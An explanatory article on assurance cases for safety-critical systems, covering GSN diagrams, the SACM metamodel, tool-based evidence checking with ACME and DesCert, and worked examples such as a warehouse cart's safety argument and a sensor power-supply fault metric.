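# Computer-assisted assurance for safety-critical systems: automating evidence and judging whether it suffices

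## What is an assurance case, and which parts of it could a computer do?

An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Companies write safety cases for offshore oil installations, railways, military equipment, some medical devices and, increasingly, self-driving vehicles. A regulator or independent assessor then reads the case and decides whether the system may go into service.

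A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the brakes still work if any single component fails". Evidence is a test result, proof, analysis, review or operating record cited to support a particular claim. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is a good enough reason to believe the claim. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) treats the explicit argument as the main novelty of assurance cases, because older guidelines essentially listed the evidence to produce and left the reasoning unstated.

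Software already produces much of the evidence in these cases, and researchers have built tools for much of the remaining work. A small example case makes it easier to see what those tools could take over.

### A small argument in GSN

The most widely used diagram notation for assurance cases is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes its current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a reference to a piece of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" describes how a goal breaks down into smaller goals.

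As an invented example, a driverless cart carries pallets around a warehouse. Its makers have identified two hazards: the cart hits a person (H1), and the load falls off (H2).

| Label | GSN element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (top claim) | The cart is acceptably safe to operate in the warehouse |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each identified hazard |
| C1 | Context | Hazard log, listing H1 and H2 |
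| A1 | Assumption | The hazard log lists every credible hazard |
| G2 | Goal | The design eliminates hazard H1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Proof that the control program orders a stop whenever the scanner reports an obstacle within two metres |
| G3 | Goal | Hazard H2 occurs no more than once in a million operating hours |
| Sn2 | Solution | Fault tree for hazard H2 |

(A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.)

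In the diagram, solid-headed arrows lead from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its solution. They mean that if G2 and G3 are both true, G1 is true as well. Hollow-headed arrows attach the context and the assumption to the strategy, and both apply to everything below it. The context sets the scope of the argument, which here covers only the hazards in the log. The assumption is a statement that the author has deliberately left unsupported.

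A GSN diagram helps readers see where to object to an argument, but drawing one does not improve the argument itself. SCSC states that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that readers must decide for themselves whether the top goal is adequately supported.

### From prescribed measures to argued cases

In early safety regulation, investigators established what had caused an accident, and the authorities then required everyone to adopt the practice that would have prevented it. Rushby considers this effective where new systems resemble old ones, as with building codes. But it does not anticipate new ways of failing, which matter more as systems become more complex and less like their predecessors.

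*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes two other problems, which a British committee on safety and health at work identified in the 1970s. Prescribed measures encouraged firms to comply without thinking and so miss chances to reduce risk. Rules also took so long to make that many were out of date before or shortly after they took effect. Britain responded with the safety case process, which requires operators to assess their own risks, put controls in place, commission independent audits and reassess as technology and circumstances change. It later extended the process to offshore oil and gas and to the railways.

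Under this goal-based approach, the regulator sets the goal and the developer has to argue that the system meets it. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives "All identified hazards have been mitigated" as a typical goal, and lists aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence among the industries where certification increasingly involves submitting an assurance case.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety, has long required a safety case argument (MISRA, *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving*, 2024). That standard deals with failures of hardware and software, but a self-driving car can also cause harm with every component in working order, for instance when its software misreads a scene. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, therefore calls for a broader case. According to *Developing Safety Case for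 Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, this case covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the developer's processes, while ISO 5083 adds guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems.

Governments have followed with rules for automated driving. The European Union requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its lifetime. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. One version is a binding regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the other is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Both call for the manufacturer to produce a documented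 safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The binding version still awaits formal adoption, which will follow under a United Nations notice (2026) unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

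The United States may do the same for trucks and buses. In May 2026 a House of Representatives committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would direct the Department of Transportation to write a safety standard built around a safety case (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The full House had not voted on it by mid-June.

These rules rely heavily on the argument. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the UN drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the draft template with existing US vehicle standards, which by law must be specific and objective. The template contains no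 quantitative performance thresholds, but it does include requirements such as one that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

With a pass/fail test, the regulator decides once, while writing the rule, how much evidence is enough. Somebody has to make that decision again for every system that is assessed with a safety case.

The older approach can work very well, as it has in civil aviation. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airplanes, sets out 71 objectives for the most critical software and gives no explicit rationale for them. Yet Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software. One explanation he offers is that DO-178C contains a sound assurance case implicitly, in the reasoning of the committee that wrote it. But an implicit case is less helpful to a developer who wants to do something new. DO-178C permits alternative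 methods if the developer explains why they meet the objectives, which is hard to do when the guidelines never explain why their own methods do. Also, the more a new system differs from earlier airplanes, the less their good record proves about it.

### Why cases are costly to build and maintain

An assurance case depends on documents and other artifacts that other people made for other purposes. System engineers write requirements. Safety engineers analyse them to find hazards and derive safety requirements, which designers turn into constraints such as a maximum failure rate or a backup component. The case may refer to all of these. Wei and colleagues point out that the artifacts come from many different languages and tools, and that evaluating the case means evaluating them too, which is often an informal, manual and error-prone process.

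Suppose the cart's manufacturer then switches to a cheaper scanner that takes five readings a second instead of ten. The control program and the diagram stay the same, and Sn1 still names the same proof. But if the proof relied on ten readings a second, it no longer applies to the cart. Somebody has to know that the proof depended on the scanner, find the proof, redo it and check everything that relied on it. A single piece of evidence can support several steps of an argument, so one change may require checking several parts of a large case. Wei and colleagues cite a study of practice which found that engineers mostly track the completeness of evidence and the effects of changes by hand, sometimes with no recorded links to follow.

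For autonomous systems, work on the assurance case continues after certification. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events and use what they learn to revise their understanding of the hazards. They therefore have to keep updating the case for as long as the vehicles are on the road.

### Four jobs that a computer might do

Automating assurance can mean any of four jobs, and a tool that does one of them well may not help with the others.

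Computers have long helped produce evidence. Test rigs run thousands of trials overnight, and fault-tree programs compute failure probabilities. A proof assistant, a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step, could confirm the proof in Sn1.

Linking evidence to claims requires keeping records. In GSN, a solution is only a noun phrase, such as "Fault tree for hazard H2". It doesn't specify the file, the version, or whether anyone has edited it since the last review. Engineers call recorded links between claims and evidence traceability. One purpose of SACM, a standard data format for assurance cases, is to let software follow these links.

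A computer can also partly check the argument's structure and logic. GSN has precise rules about form. For example, a strategy may lead to a goal but not directly to a solution, and no goal may support itself, even through a long loop. A program can test a diagram against such rules without interpreting its text. Checking the logic is harder. A program can check a deductive step, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, once someone has written it in a formal language. But many steps in real cases are inductive, which means their premises give strong reasons for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rushby reports that there is no generally agreed way to assess such arguments.

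The remaining task is judging sufficiency, which means deciding whether the argument and evidence justify accepting the top claim for the decision at hand. A system may meet an unlimited variety of circumstances, and its developers can examine only some of them, so every case leaves some doubt, and someone must decide whether it leaves too much. Some researchers have proposed calculating a level of confidence for the top claim, but someone would still have to decide how much confidence is enough for this cart in a building with these people.

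A computer could do the other three jobs perfectly on a case that is not good enough. Suppose every tool gives the cart's case a clean result. The proof and the fault tree's arithmetic are correct, and each solution points to the current version of the right file. The diagram obeys the rules of GSN, and the top claim follows from the two hazard claims together with assumption A1, that the hazard log is complete. Then the cart's battery catches fire while charging. Nobody had put battery fires in the log, so A1 was false. The tools did not flag it because GSN requires no evidence for an assumption, and A1 was present and correctly attached. Only someone who knew about batteries, or who asked what else could go wrong, would have seen that the case was insufficient.

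### Verification, validation and defeaters

Something similar can happen inside a single piece of evidence. Verification means checking that a design or program meets its stated specification. The proof in Sn1 is verification, because it shows that the control program meets its specification to order a stop when the scanner reports an obstacle within two metres. Validation means checking that the specification, or the model behind a proof, matches the real need and the real world. If a fully loaded cart at top speed takes three metres to stop, the specification is inadequate, and the cart could hit someone even though the proof is correct.

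Airplane incidents show that this distinction matters in practice. Rushby knew of no serious incident caused by faulty software, but he noted that some had been traced to faulty requirements, where the software had met its specification. Wei and colleagues likewise argue that formally proving properties of a model is never enough without a further argument that ties the model to the actual hardware and software.

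Verification suits computers because it compares a program with its specification, and both can be put in a form that a machine can read. Validation is harder to automate because one side of the comparison is the real world. Simulation can help, but then someone has to show that the simulator is realistic. This is why the UN rules, which accept virtual testing as evidence, require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible.

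Reviewers also need a way to record their doubts. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. In an online catalogue of GSN terms, fortiss defines it as a source of challenge to any part of an argument, including contexts and assumptions.

In the cart's second hazard, for example, two clamps hold the load, which falls only if both let go. Each clamp has a one in a thousand chance of failing in any given hour. The fault tree treats the two failures as independent and multiplies the chances, which gives one in a million, just within the limit in G3. A reviewer then points out that both clamps draw power from the same cable and open when they lose power, so the failures are not independent. If the cable fails once in ten thousand hours, the load falls about a hundred times more often than G3 allows, even though the multiplication was correct.

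The manufacturer might answer this defeater by showing that the cart has two cables, in which case G3 stands. If the manufacturer cannot answer it, it has to change the design or withdraw the claim. SCSC recommends reviewing arguments in this adversarial way to remove potential bias. One such bias, according to Rushby, is that people, including those who assess assurance cases, tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe.

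## How does the SACM standard make an assurance case readable by machines?

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) can record the details that a GSN solution such as "Fault tree for hazard H2" leaves out, including the file's location, version and date. It also has links that a program can follow from a claim to its evidence.

### Why a drawing is not enough

A metamodel defines the types of element that a certain kind of model may contain, the information each element carries and how elements may connect. It is somewhat like a blank form, of which the cart's assurance case is one completed copy. A program that can read one completed copy can read any other.

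GSN has rules about which shapes may connect, so a toolmaker can write a metamodel for it. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) lists several tools that have one, including AdvoCATE, D-Case Editor, ASCE, Astah GSN and CertWare. These tools can check that a case is well-formed, meaning that it obeys the structural rules of its notation. But each tool has its own metamodel, so a case that a supplier writes in one tool may not open correctly in the manufacturer's tool.

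According to Wei and colleagues in *ACCESS*, GSN solutions do not identify a file because engineers first used GSN, and the similar notation Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), to write physical documents, which cite other documents by name. A program that checks a GSN diagram can confirm that G3 has a solution, but not that the fault tree exists.

### Who wrote SACM, and which version is current

The Object Management Group (OMG), a non-profit consortium for computer-industry standards, publishes SACM as well as UML, a widely used notation for software designs. MITRE, Adelard, KDM Analytics, Lockheed Martin and Benchmark Consulting submitted SACM to OMG, with support from the University of York, Carnegie Mellon University and Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. York brought its experience of GSN, and Adelard brought its experience of CAE.

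SACM started as two separately developed formats, one for arguments and one for evidence. Both existed by mid-2010, according to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2019), the specification of version 2.1. Version 1.0 joined them in a common container without changing either much. OMG tried to merge them properly in version 1.1, but the changes were too large for a minor release. Version 2.0, published in March 2018, completed the merger, added support for reusable templates and brought the format closer to GSN. Version 2.1 followed in 2020 with SACM's own graphical notation.

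OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the current formal version. OMG published a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026 for information only, and developers who want to comply with the standard should follow the formal version. The description below uses the main element types of version 2.1, which version 2.3 keeps.

A tool conforms to SACM if it can import and export files in the standard's XML-based format. For version 2.3, OMG defines five compliance points, which cover arguments, artifacts, terminology, complete assurance cases, and a profile that lets UML tools handle SACM. Support for complete cases is mandatory. SACM makes it possible for a tool to open the evidence and check that it is up to date, but none of the five points requires either.

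### The parts of a SACM file

An AssuranceCasePackage holds a complete case and can contain smaller packages for arguments, artifacts and terminology. Elements in these packages can carry a unique identifier, a name and a description. The description can hold the same statement in several languages, including a formal language that a program can reason about.

The artifact package describes the engineering products the case refers to. Each Artifact has a version and a creation date, and other entries can add its provenance. For the cart's fault tree, a Resource could give the file's location, and a Participant could name the engineer who drew it or the program that calculated the result. A Technique could name the method, an Activity could give the start and end of the analysis, and an Event could give the date of the last review. A Property can hold any other characteristic, such as whether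 a test passed. Authors connect these entries with an ArtifactAssetRelationship and use its name and description to explain how they relate.

The terminology package holds definitions that authors can reuse throughout the case. A Term can also point to the thing it names, so the "H2" in a claim can link to H2's entry in the hazard log.

The argument package contains the reasoning. It holds each Claim, along with each ArtifactReference, which points to an entry in the artifact package. Three types of link do most of the work:

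- AssertedInference connects one or more premises to a conclusion.
- AssertedEvidence connects an ArtifactReference to a claim that it helps establish.
- AssertedContext connects a claim, or a piece of reasoning, to information that sets its scope or to a precondition.

Two other types of link connect artifacts to each other, for example when a test plan supports a test report. OMG warns that these links can be ambiguous, and suggests that authors write out the claims they draw from each artifact and link the claims instead.

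Each claim also has a declaration, which records the claim's status. OMG defines six declarations, and the 2019 paper by Wei and colleagues matches four of them to GSN elements.

| Declaration | Meaning | GSN equivalent in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The author puts the claim forward and should support it (the default) | Goal |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to provide support | Undeveloped goal |
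| assumed | The author takes the claim as true without supporting it | Assumption |
| axiomatic | The author considers the claim true as it stands, so it needs no support | Justification |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument defeats the claim | None |
| asCited | The claim takes its status from another claim that it cites | None |

Authors choose these declarations, so the cart's manufacturer could declare assumption A1 (that the hazard log lists every credible hazard) axiomatic. A tool would accept this even though a reviewer probably should not.

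### The cart's case in SACM

Wei and colleagues also wrote a program that translates GSN diagrams into SACM. Most elements convert directly, but strategies take more work because GSN draws a strategy as a box between goals, while SACM attaches the reasoning as a note to the link between them. For the cart, the program would find G1 above strategy S1 and G2 and G3 below it, then create a single inference from the two lower goals to G1. It would also reverse the direction, since GSN arrows run from a conclusion to its support and SACM links run the other way.

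With some invented version numbers, the cart's case could look like this:

| In the GSN diagram | In SACM | Details that a program can use |
|---|---|---|
| G1: the cart is acceptably safe | Claim, asserted | Target of inference I1 |
| S1: argument over each hazard | ArgumentReasoning, attached to AssertedInference I1 | I1 runs from G2 and G3 to G1 |
| C1: hazard log | ArtifactReference, linked to S1 by AssertedContext | Hazard log, version 4 |
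| A1: the log is complete | Claim, assumed, linked to S1 by AssertedContext | No support expected |
| G2: the design eliminates H1 | Claim, asserted | Target of evidence link E1 |
| Sn1: proof about the control program | ArtifactReference, linked to G2 by AssertedEvidence E1 | Proof file, version 2, which relies on the scanner data sheet, version 1 |
| G3: H2 is rare enough | Claim, asserted | Target of evidence link E2 |
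| Sn2: fault tree | ArtifactReference, linked to G3 by AssertedEvidence E2 | Fault tree file, version 3 |

The entry for the proof contains something that the diagram lacked. An ArtifactAssetRelationship named "relies on" connects the proof to the scanner's data sheet.

A program can now answer several questions about the case without interpreting any English. To find unsupported claims, it looks for claims that are not the target of any inference or evidence link, excluding those declared assumed, axiomatic or asCited. The cart's case has none, but if somebody deletes the reference to the fault tree, the program will list G3. Another query could list every assumed claim, so that a reviewer knows to consider A1.

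The program finds outdated evidence by comparing the version recorded in the case with the version of the file at the recorded location. Suppose the manufacturer switches to the cheaper, slower scanner and issues version 2 of the data sheet. The program detects the mismatch, follows the "relies on" relationship to the proof, and then follows E1 to G2 and I1 to G1. It can then report that the proof and both claims need rechecking.

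The provenance entries are similarly useful. If the manufacturer learns of a bug in the program that calculated the fault tree, a query can find every other result from that program and the claims that depend on those results.

These checks depend on accurate and complete records. The version field is optional text, so if an engineer edits a file without changing its version number, the comparison won't detect the change. A team could avoid this by storing a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, as a Property. A program can follow the "relies on" relationship only if someone has recorded it.

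### Why the links are open to dispute

SACM treats the links in an argument, like the claims, as assertions. In versions 2.1 and 2.3 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, an AssertedInference records an inference that a user declares to exist, and declaring it "is itself an assertion on behalf of the user". A link can therefore have any of the six declarations, and claims can support or attack it.

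This is useful because an argument can fail even when all its premises are true. If the cart's battery catches fire, G2 and G3 can both be true while G1 is false. A reviewer who suspects that the hazard log is incomplete has no reason to object to G2 or G3, but can mark inference I1 as needsSupport and ask how the manufacturer looked for hazards. The manufacturer might respond with a metaClaim, which is a claim about another assertion. It could give a reason for confidence in I1, such as that two independent teams searched for hazards and found the same ones.

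Links also have a setting called isCounter, which reverses their purpose. The reviewer who noticed that both of the cart's clamps share a power cable could cite the wiring diagram as counter-evidence against G3, asserting that the load falls more often than the limit allows. The reviewer could instead direct a counter-inference at E2, the link between the fault tree and G3. That would mean only that this fault tree is a bad reason to believe G3, which might still be true. A program can store either objection and trace which claims it affects, but the reviewer has to decide which one the wiring diagram justifies.

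### Citations, templates and constraints

Suppliers often write assurance cases for their own components. The scanner's maker might have a case for the claim that its scanner detects any obstacle within two metres. The cart's manufacturer can cite this claim instead of copying it. The supplier lists the claim in a package interface, which makes selected parts of its case available to others, and the manufacturer connects the two cases with a package binding. The manufacturer's version of the claim has the declaration asCited. If the supplier later declares the original defeated, the manufacturer's version becomes defeated as well.

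Wei and colleagues use this method to combine cases for the on-board and trackside parts of the European Train Control System. They caution that a system made of safe parts may still be unsafe, because the parts may depend on each other in subtle ways. The people who write each case still have to identify those dependencies.

Authors can also mark an element as abstract, which makes it part of a template. A template might contain the claim "The design eliminates hazard X", with X to be filled in later. An ImplementationConstraint gives the conditions that an abstract element must satisfy to become concrete. For the cart, a constraint could require one claim for every entry in the hazard log. If the author writes the constraint in a language that a program can execute, a tool could read the log and create the claims. If somebody later adds battery fires to the log, the tool could add a third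 hazard claim and mark it needsSupport.

SACM does not restrict the language of these constraints. Authors can write them in plain English, but then a person has to apply them. The specification reserves constraints for abstract elements, but ACME, a prototype SACM tool described in *ACCESS*, uses them more broadly. It stores executable rules in the constraints of artifacts and runs them to check the evidence. SACM does not require tools to run these rules, so another conforming tool could import the same file without running them.

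### No rule for how much evidence is enough

OMG states that representing an argument in SACM does not imply that the argument is complete, valid or correct, and that SACM does not cover its evaluation or acceptance by others. An AssertedEvidence link records the author's assertion that an artifact helps establish a claim. The specification has no rule for how many tests a claim needs or when it needs a proof, so a file that supported "The cart is acceptably safe" with a single test log would still be well-formed.

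One aim of SACM 2.0 was to better support ISO/IEC 15026-2, the international standard on assurance cases. That standard, *Systems and software engineering*, sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of a case but, like SACM, sets none for the quality of the contents.

Version 2.4 may go somewhat further. Its working text, OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, includes an optional part on assessment, which lets several assessors record different judgements of the same case. They can mark gaps, remove elements and propose replacements. The text would also redefine an evidence link to mean that the evidence is "enough" for the link to stand undefeated, but it provides no test of what is enough. Assessors can base a verdict on logic, a rule they specify, or their own opinion, which is the default.

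Another optional part lets users give claims a numerical strength and state whether a premise is necessary for a conclusion, sufficient for it, or only makes it more probable. In an example from the working text of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a suspect's yellow coat raises the strength of the claim that he is the killer to 0.6. Users have to supply the numbers and any formula for calculating one strength from others. The cart's manufacturer could use SACM to record a strength of 0.99 for G1, but would still have to justify that figure.

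### Tools and adoption

Tool support has lagged behind the standard. Wei and colleagues reported in 2019 that the tools claiming to support SACM had been built for version 1, which version 2.0 changed significantly. ASCE claimed to support version 2.0, but its published mapping still used the old elements. SACM also had no graphical notation at the time, and Wei and colleagues called building models without one tedious and error-prone. They developed ACME partly so that engineers could continue to draw GSN diagrams while using SACM to manage evidence and terminology.

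The conclusion that SACM is more expressive than GSN comes from principal contributors to SACM who also originated GSN, so they are judging their own designs. They acknowledge that ACME cannot guarantee that a case is compelling, and that developers remain responsible for the case's accuracy.

Automation is also harder because SACM does not specify how a case should refer to an outside file, or to part of one, such as a single event in a fault tree. One example stores a file's location in a Property, but the specification also has a location field in Resource and an external reference field in Term. If the cart's manufacturer and its regulator use tools that look in different places, the regulator's tool could display the whole argument and still fail to find the evidence. OMG lists the ability to refer to other models, and to elements within them, among the changes in version 2.4.

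*ACCESS*, by Wei and colleagues, appeared five years after the 2019 paper and shares some of its authors. It says that SACM had the essential concepts for a complete assurance case in the form of a model, but that the approaches and tools to achieve one still did not exist, and the researchers' own tool was a prototype.

Industry made little use of SACM when version 2.1 came out, and the main worked examples come from research projects. Commercial interest may have grown since then. The UML profile in version 2.3 lets engineers use SACM in modelling software they may already have. OMG lists Sparx Systems, which sells such software, and the defence company Northrop Grumman among the contributors to version 2.4. Their involvement does not show that engineers are using SACM to get products certified.

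## How do tools produce evidence and tie it to safety claims?

ACME, Wei and colleagues' prototype SACM tool, can open the files that an assurance case cites and check their contents. It supports ACCESS, a method in which engineers develop a system and its assurance case together in seven steps. The first five take place before the system goes into service, and the last two re-evaluate the case while the system operates.

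### From a claim to a check

The main example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. The vehicle could hit an obstacle or cause a splash that endangers workers and equipment around the pond. A safety controller, the Last Response Engine, sits between the operator and the autopilot, which takes instructions only from the controller. When the vehicle runs autonomously, the controller normally lets it travel at full speed but switches to a "high caution" mode near an obstacle.

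The engineers first specified the vehicle's functions, analysed its hazards and modelled its architecture. They then created a module of the assurance case for each main part, and described the controller's behaviour as a state machine, a diagram of modes and the conditions for moving between them. One claim in the case is that when the controller detects a close stationary obstacle, it commands the autopilot to enter high caution mode and slow to 0.1 metres per second. Three smaller claims support it: the controller changes mode when there is a risk of collision, it sends the command to slow down, and it never deadlocks, which would leave it unable to act.

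ACME checks the evidence for such claims as follows:

1. The GSN solution beneath the claim cites an artifact entry in the SACM file.
2. The artifact entry gives the type and location of the evidence file, such as a spreadsheet, a model or a proof.
3. For a model or spreadsheet, the entry also holds a rule, which is a short program that returns true or false.
4. When an engineer selects "evaluate", ACME follows the citations to the artifacts. It runs the rules itself, but sends proof files to Isabelle, a proof assistant.
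5. If a rule returns false or Isabelle reports an error, ACME marks the problem in the diagram.

To demonstrate the last step, Wei and colleagues put an error into the proof that the controller never deadlocks. ACME marked the solution beneath that claim. The mark means the claim has lost its evidence, but not necessarily that it is false. A proof can fail because the design is faulty or because someone wrote the proof badly, and an engineer has to find out which.

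All three checks concern the model of the controller. The case also has a place for validation activities such as software testing, but the engineers left that part undeveloped.

### A worked example: the power supply

Another rule checks a spreadsheet about the power supply of the vehicle's proximity sensor. For each part, the engineers listed how often it fails (in failures per billion hours), how it fails, whether that failure would violate a safety goal, and how much of the danger a safety mechanism removes.

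| Part | Failure rate | Safety-related | Dangerous failure | Share of failures | Caught by a safety mechanism | Remaining dangerous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diode | 10 | Yes | Open circuit | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| Two capacitors | 2 each | Yes | None listed | | | |
| Inductor | 15 | Yes | Open circuit | 30% | 0% | 4.5 |
| Resistor | 1 | No | None listed | | | |
| Lamp | 150 | No | None listed | | | |
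| Microcontroller | 100 | Yes | Memory failure | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The rule calculates the single-point fault metric (SPFM), which is roughly the share of safety-related failures that are not immediately dangerous. A single-point fault violates a safety goal by itself, with no safety mechanism to prevent it. A residual fault is one that slips past a safety mechanism. The formula is:

SPFM = 1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults) ÷ (total failure rate of safety-related parts)

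The dangerous rates add up to 3 + 4.5 + 1 = 8.5. The rates for all safety-related parts total 10 + 2 + 2 + 15 + 100 = 129. The SPFM is therefore 1 − 8.5/129, or 93.4%, which is above the 90% target that Wei and colleagues assumed, so the rule returns true and the spreadsheet can serve as evidence.

This result depends heavily on the engineers' claim that error correction catches 99% of the microcontroller's memory failures. If it caught only 94%, the microcontroller would contribute 6 dangerous failures instead of 1, and the SPFM would fall to 89.5%. The check fails if error correction catches 94.6% or less of memory failures.

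The rule takes each part's remaining dangerous rate straight from the last column without checking it against the coverage column. If someone typed the 1 in the last column by hand, a colleague could later lower the coverage from 99% to 50% without changing the result. A spreadsheet formula would keep the two columns consistent, but neither the formula nor the rule could establish that error correction really catches 99% of failures. The case needs separate evidence for that, such as tests in which engineers deliberately corrupt the memory.

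Empty cells can also affect the result. The rule treats a blank as a "no", so it cannot distinguish a failure that an engineer has judged harmless from one that nobody has considered. For example, the spreadsheet lists 70% of the diode's failures as short circuits, but the cell for whether these violate a safety goal is blank. If they did, they would add 7 to the dangerous rate and lower the SPFM to 88.0%.

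### Rules can be wrong

The rules are programs, so they can contain mistakes. To support the claim that the controller changes mode when there is a risk of collision, Wei and colleagues wrote a query about three transitions in the state machine, named t4, t5 and t6 in their text. But the published query stores t6 under the name t5 and t7 under the name t6, so it never selects the real t5. It also looks for a distance function called "hdst", which is spelled "hdist" in the text.

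These may only be printing errors, since the paper shows a shortened version of the query. But in a working tool, the misspelt function name would make the query reject a correct model, and an engineer would probably investigate. Selecting the wrong transition would be worse, because the query could accept a model in which t5 is faulty without warning anyone.

Even if every name were right, the query could still give the wrong result. Transition t4 should take the vehicle into high caution mode when its speed is at least 0.1 metres per second and the nearest stationary obstacle is within a set distance. The query checks that the condition has this form and uses the right name for the distance limit, but it doesn't check the limit's value, so it would still pass if someone set the limit to one centimetre. It would also fail if the two halves of the condition were written in the opposite order,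 even though the vehicle would behave the same way.

Reviewers therefore need to treat rules as part of the case. They can test a rule by breaking the model on purpose and checking whether the rule detects the fault, much as Wei and colleagues did with the deadlock proof.

### When the design changes

Change-impact analysis identifies which parts of an assurance case a design change affects. A tool can follow recorded links from the changed file to find every claim linked to it, as in the example of the cart's cheaper scanner, but many of those claims still hold. A tool can also rerun the checks and report which ones now fail. That gives engineers a shorter list, but it misses any change that no rule tests for.

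ACME reruns the checks, so a rule fails if someone deletes a transition it requires, and the proof fails if a change to the state machine introduces a deadlock. Rechecking is fast enough to do often. Wei and colleagues' largest real collection of models had 5,689 elements and took about four seconds to check. Copies of the same models, totaling several million elements, took 48 seconds, but a set a hundred times larger exhausted the computer's memory.

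An engineer still has to start the evaluation. Wei and colleagues plan to connect ACME to a version control system, which records every change to a file, so that the tool can analyse the impact of changes automatically.

A failed check also needs interpreting. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the microcontroller in the power supply with one that fails half as often, and error correction still catches 99% of its memory failures. The rate of dangerous failures falls from 8.5 to 8, so the power supply is slightly safer. But the total failure rate falls from 129 to 79, which lowers the SPFM to 89.9%, and ACME reports that the check failed. The report is correct, because the SPFM measures the proportion of failures that are dangerous, not how often they happen. Someone has to decide whether to improve the other parts or argue that the target is unsuitable for this design.

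### Connecting many tools: the Evidential Tool Bus

ACME runs its rules with one tool and checks proofs with another. In 2005 Rushby proposed a more general arrangement, the Evidential Tool Bus, which would let different verification tools supply evidence to the same assurance case. Wei and colleagues report that another team built such a system in 2013. They also consider Isabelle an evidential tool bus, because it can call other tools and combine their results.

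With this design, the attached tools generate the evidence, and the bus links their results to the case. People still have to choose the tools, decide what each one should analyse, and make sure that the results fit together. For the warehouse cart, one tool might prove that the control program orders a stop when an obstacle is two metres away, and another might calculate that the cart needs 1.9 metres to stop. If the first distance is measured from the scanner and the second from a bumper 30 centimetres further forward, the bumper is only 1.7 metres from the obstacle when the program orders the stop, so the cart can hit someone even though both results are correct.

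### Generating evidence during development: DesCert

In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) describe tools that generate evidence while engineers are still designing the software. The work was part of ARCOS, a US defence research program on automating certification. The researchers object to collecting evidence afterwards because people who certify a finished product tend to look for confirmation that it is safe, and gaps found that late may cost too much to fix.

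The DesCert team also wanted designs that allow "efficient" arguments, meaning arguments in which a sceptical reviewer can easily find any flaws. Their counterexample is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe that the designers had placed dangerously close to a fuel tank. All 14 people on board died. In the team's view, the safety case distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could ignite it.

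They tried their approach on a new safety module for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones, and tested it in a simulator. The module responds when the battery runs low, when the drone loses GPS or contact with the ground, and when it leaves its permitted area. Engineers write the requirements in CLEAR, a formal language that reads much like English. A program called Text2Test then looks for conflicts and gaps, generates tests, and translates the requirements into a model. Sally, a model checker, tries to prove that a model always has a given property or to find a case where it doesn't.

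Writing the requirements revealed some of the most important problems. Under the original plan, the drone would return to its launch site when its battery was low, but it cannot find its way back without GPS. The team added a rule that the drone should land immediately if its battery is low and it has no GPS. The plan also gave equal priority to three ways of leaving the permitted area, so different programmers could have made the drone respond differently when two happened at once. The team fixed this by ranking the three in order of priority.

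Text2Test found no conflicts in the resulting requirements but reported gaps. For example, one set of requirements gave the drone no command when GPS was available and the battery level was 51. The team concluded that this was not a fault, because those are normal flying conditions and another set of requirements covered them.

Sally's successful checks also need careful interpretation, because at least two of the formal properties covered less than was intended. One property, stated in words, was that the module must not remain in its normal state when the battery falls below a threshold. The formal version fixed the battery level at 19, so the check did not cover lower levels such as 18 or 5. In another case, the original plan was for the drone to return to the launch site after losing contact with the ground three times, but the property covered only what happens after more than three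 losses. A program that waited for a fourth loss would satisfy the property that Sally checked but not the plan.

Some of the evidence is reusable. DesCert includes a tool called Radler, which builds software out of components that run at regular intervals and send each other messages. Its developers used a proof assistant to prove several facts about the timing of any such system. One of them gives the number of cycles, *k*, that a component must wait without receiving a message before it can conclude that the sender has failed:

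*k* × (receiver's shortest interval) > (longest message delay) + (sender's longest interval)

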